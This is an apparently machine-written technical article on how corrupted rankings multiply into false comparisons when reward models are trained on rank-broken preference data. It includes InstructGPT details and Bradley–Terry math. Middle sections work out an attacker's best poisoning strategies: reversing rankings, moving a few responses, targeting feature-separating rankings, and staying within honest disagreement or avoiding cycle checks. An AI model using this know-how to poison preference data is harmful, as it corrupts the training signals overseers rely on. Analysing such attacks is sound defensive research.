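# How one corrupted ranking becomes many poisoned comparisons in reward model training

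## How a ranking of responses becomes training pairs

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score that should be higher for better responses. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models in general as proxies for the designer's objective. For chatbots, developers usually obtain this proxy by learning it from people's preferences, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Any error in the scores becomes an error in the target of the last step, so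 the data used to train a reward model deserve some suspicion.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. Labelers, the people who judge responses, say which of several responses they prefer rather than giving each one a score, and training adjusts the model so that its scores fit those choices. The typical training example therefore consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Lambert points out that a comparison can be useful even when both responses are correct or both are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Two reasonable labelers may disagree, and a labeler may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

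### Six pairs from four responses

Comparing responses two at a time is slow because five responses make ten pairs to judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one reason for asking labelers to rank all five instead. The labeler reads each response once and sorts them.

Suppose a labeler sees four responses, A, B, C and D, and puts them in that order, best to worst. The order implies six comparisons:

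- A beats B, A beats C, A beats D
- B beats C, B beats D
- C beats D

A k-way ranking orders k responses to one prompt, and each pairwise comparison it contains is an implied pair. The top response ranks above k−1 others, the next above k−2, and so on, for a total of k(k−1)/2 implied pairs. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

Rank-breaking means turning a ranking into such pairs and then treating the pairs as separate observations. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, who train reward models for simulated robot arms, note that rank-breaking keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. A little counting shows what that structure is. Six separate either-or judgments on four responses can come out in 64 ways. Only 24 of these correspond to an order of the four responses; the other 40 contain a circle, such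 as A over B, B over C and C over A. A labeler who ranks cannot produce a circle. Once A is above B and B is above C, the comparison of A with C follows without any further act of judgment. After rank-breaking, though, "A beats C" enters the training data just as if someone had looked at those two responses and decided. (Using all the implied pairs is the common way to break a ranking, though not the only one.)

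### The probability of a pair and the probability of a ranking

To learn scores from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects the two. For pairs the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write s(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A beats B) = exp s(A) / [exp s(A) + exp s(B)] = σ(s(A) − s(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing.

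Training consists in adjusting the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing a loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)).

If A scores 2 points higher than B and A is labeled the winner, the loss is about 0.13. If B is labeled the winner, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually past each other. The "winner" in this formula is whichever response was labeled the winner, so the quality of the text enters the formula only through the label.

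The Plackett–Luce model does for a whole ranking what Bradley–Terry does for a pair. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and continue until one is left. For the order A, B, C, D the probability is

P(A, B, C, D) = exp s(A) / [exp s(A) + exp s(B) + exp s(C) + exp s(D)]
× exp s(B) / [exp s(B) + exp s(C) + exp s(D)]
× exp s(C) / [exp s(C) + exp s(D)].

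A fourth factor, for choosing D from a list that contains only D, equals 1 and can be omitted. In general, if s(i) is the score of the response in place i, the probability of ranking k responses in this order is the product of exp s(i) / [exp s(i) + exp s(i+1) + … + exp s(k)] for i from 1 to k−1. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum of k−1 terms, one for each choice.

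When k = 2, only one factor remains, exp s(A) / [exp s(A) + exp s(B)]. This is the Bradley–Terry probability, so the two losses are identical. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats Plackett–Luce as a strict generalization of the pairwise model.

Plackett–Luce and rank-breaking assign different probabilities to a ranking once it has three or more responses (k ≥ 3). Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The three Plackett–Luce choices have probabilities of about 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, and their product is 0.31. Rank-breaking gives six Bradley–Terry probabilities, whose product is 0.29. The gap is small here, but the two products measure different things. The first is the probability of this order among the 24 possible orders, and the second is the probability that six independent comparisons would all agree with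 it. Independent comparisons can also form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking rules out.

Plackett–Luce ranking models, like pairwise models, learn only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each Plackett–Luce fraction by the same factor, so the probability does not change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* incorrectly says that ranking models, unlike pairwise models, learn an absolute scale of reward.

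### The InstructGPT data

The best-documented case of training a reward model on rankings is still InstructGPT, the set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could identify potentially harmful outputs.

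The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, with 26,584 from users of OpenAI's commercial interface and 6,623 from the labelers themselves. For each prompt, the labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses, which the team chose "to speed up comparison collection". A labeler first graded every response for overall quality from 1 to 7 and recorded various other notes, then put all the responses in order. The ranking interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. Tied pairs have no winner, and the team dropped them before training.

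The 33,207 rankings would yield about 199,000 pairs if every prompt had 4 responses, and about 1.2 million if every prompt had 9. The true number lies between these, minus the tied pairs. Ouyang and colleagues trained on all the remaining pairs. The model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one pool, so they kept each prompt's pairs together and divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs.

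The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, whose judgments did not go into the training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. So even honest, screened and paid training labelers disagreed more than a quarter of the time. Since there is no master list of correct orders to check a ranking against, the sensible baseline is the clean ranking, which is the order the same labeler would have given without interference, including any mistakes and personal taste. A corrupted ranking is one whose order an attacker has changed from that baseline. Honest labelers disagree so often that differing from a colleague's ranking is not enough to identify a ranking as corrupted.

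### Where rankings survive

Much of the public data for reward models in 2025 and 2026 consists of single pairs rather than longer rankings. Lambert illustrates current practice with a scale on which the labeler marks how strongly they prefer one of two responses, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences. Other projects build on such releases. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also from NVIDIA, reports a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, including data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on a pool of about 109,000 pairs whose sources include HelpSteer3. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only pairwise data in its experiments.

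Collectors of pair data can get more labels per prompt by asking more people about the same pair. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has 10,461 items, each with two responses and four annotators. One dishonest annotation in this dataset can produce at most one false comparison.

Some datasets record only an annotator's favorite from a small set of responses and leave the rest unordered. One is Community Alignment, which was collected from annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 of its four-way choices into 9,432 pairs by comparing each favorite with each of the three other responses. In general, a favorite chosen from k responses yields only k−1 pairs. Pairs can also be built from ratings. Lambert describes how the makers of UltraFeedback,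 a dataset of machine-made judgments, paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, which produced one pair however many responses had been rated.

Full rankings come mainly from machines. Katkuri and colleagues say pairs are popular with human labelers partly because it is hard to order many candidates when the differences are subtle. A model can rank several candidates in one query, and do so repeatedly without tiring. In Katkuri and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, ranks 3, 4 or 5 snapshots of a robot's progress at a time. They also break these rankings into 3, 6 or 10 pairs, respectively, for comparison with Plackett–Luce. Wu and colleagues call many modern preference datasets "naturally listwise", and in their online experiments a reward model ranks fresh responses from the language model in training.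 *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also uses ranking labels, to fine-tune a family of reward models named POLAR.

This description comes from published work and may not match what the largest companies do. Lambert considers the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the field.

### An attacker who can only reorder

Suppose an attacker tries to distort a reward model by reordering the responses in some of the rankings, but cannot write responses, change prompts or alter the training code. The attacker might be a contractor who submits dishonest rankings, an outsider with access to the label file, or whoever controls the model that does the ranking.

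The attacker can only reorder the responses already on the list. If none of the nine responses to a prompt is harmful, no reordering can directly teach the reward model to favor a harmful response to that prompt. The corrupted comparisons also have to fit a single consistent order, whereas an attacker who corrupts individual pairs could flip any set of comparisons, even if the result is a cycle such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

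Wu and colleagues study a similar setting, where they fix the prompt and the list of responses and let only the ranking label vary, up to the worst possible order. They are concerned with inconsistent annotators, near-ties and reward-model errors rather than sabotage. The motive doesn't change the mathematics, but a saboteur can choose which rankings to corrupt and how, instead of scattering errors as careless labelers do.

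If an attacker reverses one 9-way ranking, whoever manages the labeling has received one bad answer to one task, but rank-breaking splits that answer into 36 comparisons, all of them false. Every honest 9-way ranking also produces 36 comparisons, so the number of false pairs can grow a great deal while their share of the data stays the same.

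## How many pairs one corrupted ranking can flip

Reversing a ranking flips every pair it implies. Other changes flip fewer, and some that look drastic flip surprisingly few. We can compare these changes by counting the pairs whose order differs between the clean and corrupted rankings. Statisticians call this count Kendall's distance, after Maurice Kendall, who introduced a closely related correlation coefficient in 1938. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same count in merging many people's rankings into one without exposing any single person's.

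Suppose the clean ranking is A, B, C, D and the corrupted one is B, D, A, C. Three of the six pairs flip, because B now ranks above A, and D now ranks above both A and C. The Kendall distance between the two rankings is therefore 3.

The number of flipped pairs also measures how much the attacker has rearranged the ranking. Cicirello (2019) notes in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* that Kendall's distance equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ranking into the other. Each such swap flips exactly one pair, so three flipped pairs need at least three swaps. Three are also enough here: A with B, then C with D, then A with D. The two numbers match for any pair of rankings because, as long as the rankings differ, some two neighbors in one are in the opposite order in the other, and swapping them removes one disagreement.

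The counts below assume that training uses every pair implied by a ranking once. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, call this a uniform breaking. They represent a rank-breaking as a graph whose points are the positions in a ranking and whose lines are the pairs it keeps. A uniform breaking has a line of equal weight between every two positions.

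### From one swap to a reversal

In the clean ranking, response 1 is the best and response k is the worst. The smallest possible change swaps two neighboring responses and flips 1 pair.

Moving one response by m places flips m pairs, because the response changes order with each of the m others it passes, while those others keep their order among themselves. Farnoud, Skachek and Milenkovic (2012), in *Error-Correction in Flash Memories via Codes in the Ulam Metric*, study the same kind of move in memory chips that store data as a ranking of electric charges. A single fault that makes a leaking cell drop from second place to eighth has the same effect as six swaps between neighbors. The longest possible move, from last place to first or from first to last, flips k−1 pairs.

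Swapping the first and last responses takes two such moves. Moving the last response to the top flips k−1 pairs. Moving the original first response, now second, to the bottom takes it past the k−2 responses in between and flips k−2 more, for a total of 2k−3. By the same reasoning, swapping the responses at positions i and j, with i above j, flips 2(j−i)−1 pairs.

Reversing a ranking of k items flips all k(k−1)/2 pairs, and no other order does. An attacker who submits a random order flips half of them on average, because each pair is equally likely to come out either way. *On Inversion Graphs of Permutations* (2025) draws a line between two items whenever they are out of order, and reversing the sequence connects exactly the pairs that were unconnected before. Any order and its reverse therefore flip every pair exactly once between them.

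| Change to the clean ranking | Flipped pairs | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbors swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last moved to first, or first to last | k−1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| First and last exchanged | 2k−3 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Random order (average) | k(k−1)/4 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Reversal | k(k−1)/2 | 1 | 6 | 21 | 36 |

With two responses there is only one pair, and every change in the table except the random order flips it. The counts diverge as k grows. From k = 4 to k = 9, the number of pairs flipped by a reversal rises sixfold, while the number flipped by exchanging first and last only triples. That exchange flips five of the six pairs in a 4-way ranking but fewer than half of the pairs in a 9-way ranking. The number of flipped pairs grows with the square of k only when a change rearranges much of the list.

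A random ranking usually flips a number of pairs fairly close to the average. The standard deviation of that number is the square root of k(k−1)(2k+5)/72, which is about 4.8 at k = 9. A labeler who answers at random will typically flip between 13 and 23 of the 36 pairs, and has a 1 in 362,880 chance of flipping all of them.

Some corrupted rankings flip no more pairs than ordinary disagreement does. Moving the worst of 9 responses to the top flips 8 of the 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among their training labelers. If that rate applies to the pairs of a 9-way ranking, two honest labelers will order about 10 of them differently.

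Counting the responses that changed place in a corrupted ranking, or adding up how far they moved, doesn't show how many pairs flipped. When the last of nine responses moves to first place, all nine change position, but only 8 pairs flip. If the first and last responses swap places instead, only two change position, but 15 pairs flip. The distances moved add up to 16 places in both cases. Statisticians call this total Spearman's footrule distance, and they call the number of flipped pairs Kendall's distance. Hillebrand and colleagues use the fact that the footrule distance always lies between Kendall's distance and twice Kendall's distance. A footrule distance of 16 therefore means that between 8 and 16 pairs have flipped.

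### When the attacker can move only a few responses

An attacker who wants a corrupted ranking to pass a quick inspection might move only a few responses and leave the rest in their clean order. Moving a response means taking it out of the ranking and putting it back somewhere else; responses that only shift to make room don't count as moved. Farnoud and colleagues show that the smallest number of moves between two rankings is k minus the length of the longest list of responses that appear in the same order in both. Each response outside that list needs one move.

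This gives a ceiling on the flips. If the attacker moves m responses, the other k−m keep their order, and none of the (k−m)(k−m−1)/2 pairs among them can flip. The most that can flip is everything else:

maximum flipped pairs = k(k−1)/2 − (k−m)(k−m−1)/2.

The attacker can reach this maximum by moving the m lowest responses to the top in reverse order. For three moves in a 9-way ranking, the result is 9, 8, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each of the three moved responses now beats the six unmoved ones, which flips 18 pairs, and the three pairs among the moved responses also flip, for a total of 21. This matches the formula, 36 − 15. Moving responses from the top to the bottom works equally well, as does a mixture of the two.

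Moving a response from the middle of a ranking can flip fewer pairs than moving one from either end. In a 9-way ranking, response 5 has four responses above it and four below. If it moves up, it can flip its pairs with the four above, but its pairs with the four below don't change. One move from the middle therefore flips at most 4 pairs, while a move from either end can flip up to 8.

At k = 9, one move can flip at most 8 pairs, two moves 15, three 21 and four 26. Further moves raise the maximum to 30, 33, 35 and finally all 36 after eight moves. Each move adds one fewer pair than the last because a pair can flip only once. Response 9 flips eight pairs when it moves to the top, including its pair with response 8. When response 8 then moves to second place, it flips only its seven pairs with responses 1 to 7. In general, the m-th move adds k−m pairs.

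The attacker's best plan therefore depends on what limits the attack. If the number of moves is limited, spreading them across rankings can flip more pairs, since four moves in a single 9-way ranking flip at most 26 pairs, but one move in each of four such rankings can flip 32. If the attacker can touch only a fixed number of rankings and doesn't care how odd they look, reversing each one produces the most false pairs.

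### The flips have to form an order

Four responses form six pairs, which can be labeled in 64 ways, but only 24 of those labelings are consistent with a ranking. An attacker who can only reorder the ranking therefore has fewer options than one who can edit each pair separately.

Three responses are enough to show where the restriction comes from. Suppose the clean order is A, B, C. Flipping only the pair of A and C would leave A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. Flipping A with B and B with C, while leaving A above C, also produces a cycle. The other six of the eight possible labelings are orders. *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics* (2025), a textbook, sets the general rule as an exercise. For any three responses A, B and C in clean order:

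- if the pair A, B and the pair B, C both flip, the pair A, C must flip too;
- if neither of those two pairs flips, the pair A, C must not flip either.

A corrupted ranking can produce a set of flips exactly when the set meets both conditions for every three responses. Each order of the k responses gives a different set of flips, so there are k! possible sets. For k = 4, these 24 sets divide as follows.

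| Number of flipped pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to choose the pairs freely | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Ways that form an order | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

An attacker who wants to flip exactly one pair in a ranking of four responses can choose any of the six pairs when editing them individually, but only the three pairs of neighbors when reordering the ranking. This restriction tightens quickly as rankings get longer. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, while their 36 pairs can be labeled in about 69 billion ways, so only about one labeling in 189,000 matches an order.

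To make the response at position j beat the one at position i, which is above it in the clean ranking, an attacker must flip at least j−i pairs. In the clean ranking, i beats any response X between them, and X beats j. If the corrupted ranking kept both of those pairs, i would still beat j, so at least one of them must flip. There are j−i−1 responses between i and j, and each requires a different pair to flip. Adding the pair of i and j itself gives the minimum of j−i. Moving the response at position j to just above the one at position i achieves this minimum.

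An attacker who can edit individual pairs can make the worst of nine responses beat the best by changing one label, but an attacker who submits a ranking must flip at least eight pairs to do the same. The seven extra pairs are also false, which may help an attacker who wants to do general damage but is a problem for one who wants to change only a single comparison.

The restriction doesn't reduce the maximum number of false pairs an attacker can create from a single ranking, because reversing the ranking flips every pair and still produces an order. However, an attacker with 36 free pair flips can spread them across 36 different prompts, while a reversal puts them all on one.

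Corrupting a whole ranking can also be harder to detect than editing a single pair. If an attacker flips one pair of responses that are not neighbors in the ranking and leaves the other pairs alone, the flipped pair forms a cycle with any response ranked between them. A program that checks each prompt's pairs for cycles would detect this, but it would not flag a reversed ranking, because all 36 of its pairs are consistent with one another.

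### Ties and partial rankings

The counts so far are for full rankings without ties. Because Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs, many InstructGPT rankings of k responses must have yielded fewer than k(k−1)/2 pairs. A group of t tied responses removes t(t−1)/2 pairs. If a labeler sorts nine responses into three groups of three, each group removes 3 pairs, and 27 of the 36 remain. Reversing the order of the groups flips all 27.

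An attacker who can also change ties can add or delete training pairs. Breaking a tie adds a pair that the clean ranking did not have. In the example with three groups, a corrupted ranking that reverses the groups and also orders the responses inside each one contains 36 pairs, of which 27 are flipped and 9 are invented. The invented pairs don't count as flipped because the clean ranking ties those responses, but they still enter training. Introducing a tie deletes a pair. A labeler who ties all nine responses removes all 36 possible comparisons without flipping any.

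Kendall's distance needs an adjustment to register such changes. Cicirello describes one by Fagin and colleagues, which counts a full point for each flipped pair and a penalty p for each pair that is tied in one ranking but not in the other. It is a proper distance when p is between 0.5 and 1. With p = 0.5, tying all nine responses gives a distance of 18, the same as the average for a random order, although the tied ranking puts no false pair into the training data. To count poisoned comparisons, it's better to report flipped, invented and deleted pairs separately. With ties, the number of flipped pairs can also differ from the number of neighbor swaps needed. In Cicirello's example with seven items and many ties, eight pairs are flipped but six swaps are enough, or four under a looser definition of a swap.

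Partial rankings lower the maximum further. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) studies feedback that names only the best few items in order, or only the winner. If a labeler ranks the top r of k responses and leaves the rest unordered below them, the ranking implies no comparisons among the remaining k−r. The number of implied pairs is then k(k−1)/2 − (k−r)(k−r−1)/2, which for nine responses is 8 when r = 1, 15 when r = 2 and 21 when r = 3.

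These numbers are the same as for one, two and three moves. *How to aggregate Top-lists* (2018) measures the distance between a full ranking and such a partial list by counting the pairs that the two put in opposite orders. Filling in the unordered part of the list with the order from the full ranking doesn't change this count. Naming the three worst responses as the top three, worst first, therefore flips exactly as many pairs as moving those three to the top of a full ranking.

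That count compares the corrupted list with the full order the labeler would have given if asked. Comparing the corrupted list with what the labeler would actually have submitted can give a much smaller number. Suppose an honest labeler would have picked response 1 out of nine, and the attacker picks response 9. Each choice implies 8 pairs, but the only pair they share is the one between responses 1 and 9. Compared with the honest submission, the attacker has flipped 1 pair, deleted 7 and invented 7. In the invented pairs, response 9 beats responses 2 to 8, which is false by the labeler's full order, but nobody recorded that order. In Community Alignment, annotators mark only a favorite among four responses, so one dishonest choice can add at most 3 false pairs by either count, half as many as reversing a full 4-way ranking.

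## How the all-pairs Bradley–Terry loss weights a corrupted ranking

Reversing a 9-way ranking creates 36 false pairs among only nine responses, and a response near the middle of the ranking gets about as many false wins as false losses. The loss function determines how much of the corruption remains after these wins and losses offset each other. The all-pairs loss sums the Bradley–Terry loss over every pair a ranking implies, and the order of the responses affects this sum only through the number of pairs each response wins.

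### Wins times scores

For a single pair, the loss −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) can also be written as

loss = log[exp s(winner) + exp s(loser)] − s(winner).

The first term stays the same if the winner and loser trade places, so the label matters only in the second. Summing over all the pairs in a ranking subtracts each response's score once for every pair it wins:

all-pairs loss = (sum over pairs of log[exp s(i) + exp s(j)]) − (sum over responses of wins(i) × s(i)).

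The first sum does not depend on the order. The second depends on it only through the number of pairs each response wins, which is k−p for the response in position p of a k-way ranking.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, derive the same split and call the wins a sufficient statistic. Once we know how many comparisons each item won, knowing which item beat which adds no information about the scores. They credit a 1963 paper by Bühlmann and Huber with the result that, among models that treat comparisons as independent given the items' strengths, only Bradley–Terry has this property.

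Training lowers the loss by adjusting scores, and the pull on a response is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to its score. A positive pull raises the score and a negative one lowers it. Differentiating the formula above gives

pull(i) = wins(i) − expected wins(i),

where the expected wins are the sum of σ(s(i) − s(j)) over the other responses j. A response that wins more pairs than its current score predicts gets a higher score.

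Reordering the ranking changes each response's wins but not its expected wins, which depend only on the reward model's current scores. The attack therefore changes a response's pull by exactly its change in wins, which is the number of places it moved. For example, a response that drops three places has its pull reduced by 3, whatever its current score.

The number of flipped pairs doesn't determine these changes. Suppose an attacker can edit individual pairs from the clean order A, B, C. Flipping only A with C leaves each response with one win. Flipping both A with B and B with C, while leaving A above C, also leaves each response with one win, so the two attacks have the same effect on every pull.

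The rule is exact only for the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert describes a variant used for Meta's Llama 2 language model that requires the winner to lead by a margin, which is larger when the labeler's preference is stronger. If two responses have equal scores and the margin is 3, flipping their pair changes each pull by about 1.9 instead of 1. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives another exception, a model with added terms for the circumstances of each comparison. Its likelihood depends on who won under which circumstances as well as on the totals.

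### Reversing A, B, C, D

Suppose the reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in agreement with the clean ranking, and the attacker reverses that ranking.

| Response | Score | Expected wins | Clean wins | Clean pull | Reversed wins | Reversed pull | Change in pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.56 | 3 | +0.44 | 0 | −2.56 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 1.88 | 2 | +0.12 | 1 | −0.88 | −1 |
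| C | 1 | 1.12 | 1 | −0.12 | 2 | +0.88 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 | 3 | +2.56 | +3 |

The expected wins for A are σ(1) + σ(2) + σ(3) = 0.73 + 0.88 + 0.95. Each column of pulls adds up to zero because the six pairs have one winner each, so the actual and expected wins both total six. A ranking can therefore spread or rearrange the scores, but it can't raise them all.

The sum of wins times scores is 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 14 for the clean ranking and 0×3 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 3×0 = 4 for the reversed one. Reversing the ranking therefore raises the loss by 10, from 1.24 to 11.24.

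Now suppose training has just begun and all four scores are equal. Each response has 1.5 expected wins. The clean pulls are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the reversed pulls have the opposite signs, so the changes are again −3, −1, +1 and +3. The loss, however, is 4.16 for both rankings, because the sum of wins times scores doesn't depend on the order when the scores are equal. Corrupted rankings therefore can't be found by their high loss at this stage, even though the corruption changes the gradient as much as it does later in training.

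The strength of the corrupted pull relative to an honest one does depend on the scores. At scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the reward model already fits the clean ranking well, so another clean ranking raises A with a pull of only 0.44. The reversed ranking lowers A with a pull of 2.56, nearly six times as strong. A good reward model gets much larger corrections from reversed data than from honest data because logistic losses usually give the most weight to the examples that the model predicts worst, whether or not an attacker wrote them.

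### The total change

The absolute changes in pull sum to the total number of places the responses moved, which is Spearman's footrule distance. Spearman introduced it as a robust alternative to his better-known rank correlation (Zeng, Adams and Bodenham, 2025, *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data*).

The footrule cannot exceed k²/2, rounded down. In a 9-way ranking, at most three responses can move down across the boundary between positions 3 and 4, and the same number must move up to fill the gaps. Across the eight boundaries between neighboring positions, the most that can cross in each direction is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 20. Counting both directions gives a maximum footrule of 40. The same count for four responses gives 8.

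Reversing the ranking reaches this maximum. At k = 9, the responses move 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 places. Response 5 stays in place, so its pull doesn't change, even though all eight of its pairs flip. It still has four wins and four losses, but the responses it beats are now the ones it used to lose to.

Other orders reach the same total as a reversal with fewer flips. The order 6, 7, 8, 9, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 moves four responses up five places each and five responses down four places each, for a total of 40 with only 20 flipped pairs. No order can reach 40 with fewer, since flipping a pair moves one win from one response to another, which adds at most 2 to the total. The 16 extra flips in a reversal don't change the total, but they concentrate it at the ends of the ranking. Response 1 loses eight wins instead of four, and response 9 gains eight instead of five.

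The loss does distinguish these two orders. If the scores follow the clean ranking and are one point apart, the rise in the loss equals half the sum of the squared moves. *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) studies how this sum of squares and the footrule constrain each other. The loss rises by 120 for the reversal of nine responses and by 90 for the order beginning with 6. These numbers are large partly because nine scores one point apart span eight points. If they spanned only three, like the scores of A to D, the reversal would raise the loss by 45. More generally, whenever the current scores agree with the clean ranking, no order raises the loss more than the reversal, because it gives the most wins to the responses with the lowest scores.

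A reversal therefore changes the pulls less than its 36 flips might suggest. A single flip between neighbors changes the pulls by a total of 2, so 36 such flips in separate rankings would change them by 72. One reversal also contains 36 flips, but it changes the pulls by only 40 because some of the changes cancel. The total still grows roughly with the square of k, since it is about half of k², compared with k(k−1) without cancellation.

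### From scores to the weights of the reward model

Training a reward model doesn't move scores directly. It adjusts the internal numbers, or weights, from which the model computes every score. The wins still describe the whole effect of the corruption on one training step, though. Each response's pull multiplies the gradient of its score with respect to the weights, so the attack changes the step by

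sum over responses of change in wins(i) × gradient of s(i).

For the reversal of A, B, C and D, the multipliers are −3, −1, +1 and +3.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, which is like training only the last layer of a network. Suppose one feature is 1 for responses that cite a source and 0 for the rest. If A and B cite sources and C and D don't, the reversal changes the pull on that feature's weight by −3 − 1 = −4, and the reward model learns to penalize citations. If only A and D cite sources, the change is −3 + 3 = 0, so the reversal has no effect on how the model learns to score citations, even though the ranking is just as wrong.

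The damage therefore depends on how the responses that rose differ from those that fell. An attacker who wants to change how the model scores a particular feature would do best to reverse rankings in which that feature separates the top responses from the bottom ones. If the feature is spread evenly through a ranking, reversing the ranking mostly adds noise to other weights. In a full neural network, the gradients of the scores also change during training, so this calculation holds for one step at a time.

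### Pooled pairs and per-ranking averaging

Training on pooled pairs gives every implied pair the same weight, so a 9-way ranking has six times the total weight of a 4-way ranking. Per-ranking averaging divides each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, which gives every ranking the same total weight.

Averaging divides the pulls by k(k−1)/2 as well. The largest possible change for one response falls from k−1 to 2/k. Here are the changes for a reversal:

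| | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied pairs | 1 | 6 | 21 | 36 |
| Largest change for one response, pooled | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Total change, pooled | 2 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Largest change for one response, averaged | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Total change, averaged | 2 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

With averaging, reversing a 9-way ranking changes the pulls by a total of 1.11, compared with 2 for flipping one ordinary pair. The number of false pairs still grows with the square of k, but their combined effect on the gradient shrinks.

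This difference matters only when a dataset contains rankings of different lengths. If every ranking has nine responses, averaging divides the honest and corrupted contributions to the gradient by 36 alike, so their balance stays the same. Developers could undo the division by taking larger training steps. They would hardly need to with the Adam optimizer, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, because it already adjusts each step for the recent size of the gradients.

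When rankings vary in length, the choice of loss also affects which ones an attacker should corrupt. If the loss pools all pairs, reversing a 9-way ranking produces a total change in pull of 40, five times the 8 from reversing a 4-way ranking. Reversing the 4-way ranking has a slightly larger effect, 1.33 against 1.11, if the loss averages over each ranking's pairs instead.

InstructGPT is the obvious case to check, since its rankings had between 4 and 9 responses. Ouyang and colleagues give its loss as equation 1, which in the notation used here is

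loss = −1/[k(k−1)/2] × E[log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))],

where E is the average over comparisons from the dataset. If k is the same for every prompt, the fraction in front is a constant. If k varies, the equation has a problem: the fraction stands outside an average over prompts with different values of k, so it isn't clear which k it refers to.

Lambert reads the equation as per-ranking averaging, which stops prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. This is probably what the InstructGPT team meant. They describe treating all the comparisons from one prompt as "a single batch element", and dividing by the number of pairs makes sense if each element is supposed to count once. But the formula also fits an ordinary average over all comparisons multiplied by some constant, which would amount to pooling.

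The two readings can give a corrupted ranking quite different weights. InstructGPT's batches contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. If one prompt in a batch has a reversed 9-way ranking and the other 63 have clean 4-way rankings, the reversed ranking has 1.6% of the batch's weight under averaging and 8.7% under pooling.

Ties add a smaller ambiguity, because the equation divides by k(k−1)/2, the number of pairs when there are no ties. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but if they are ranked in three tied groups of three, only 27 pairs are left for training. Dividing their loss by 27 would give this ranking the same weight as an untied one, while dividing by 36 would give it only three quarters of that weight. If the divisor is 36, an attacker who breaks all the ties also increases the ranking's weight.

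### Shuffled pairs and overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled InstructGPT's comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. Grouping the comparisons by prompt gave much better validation accuracy and loss. It also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

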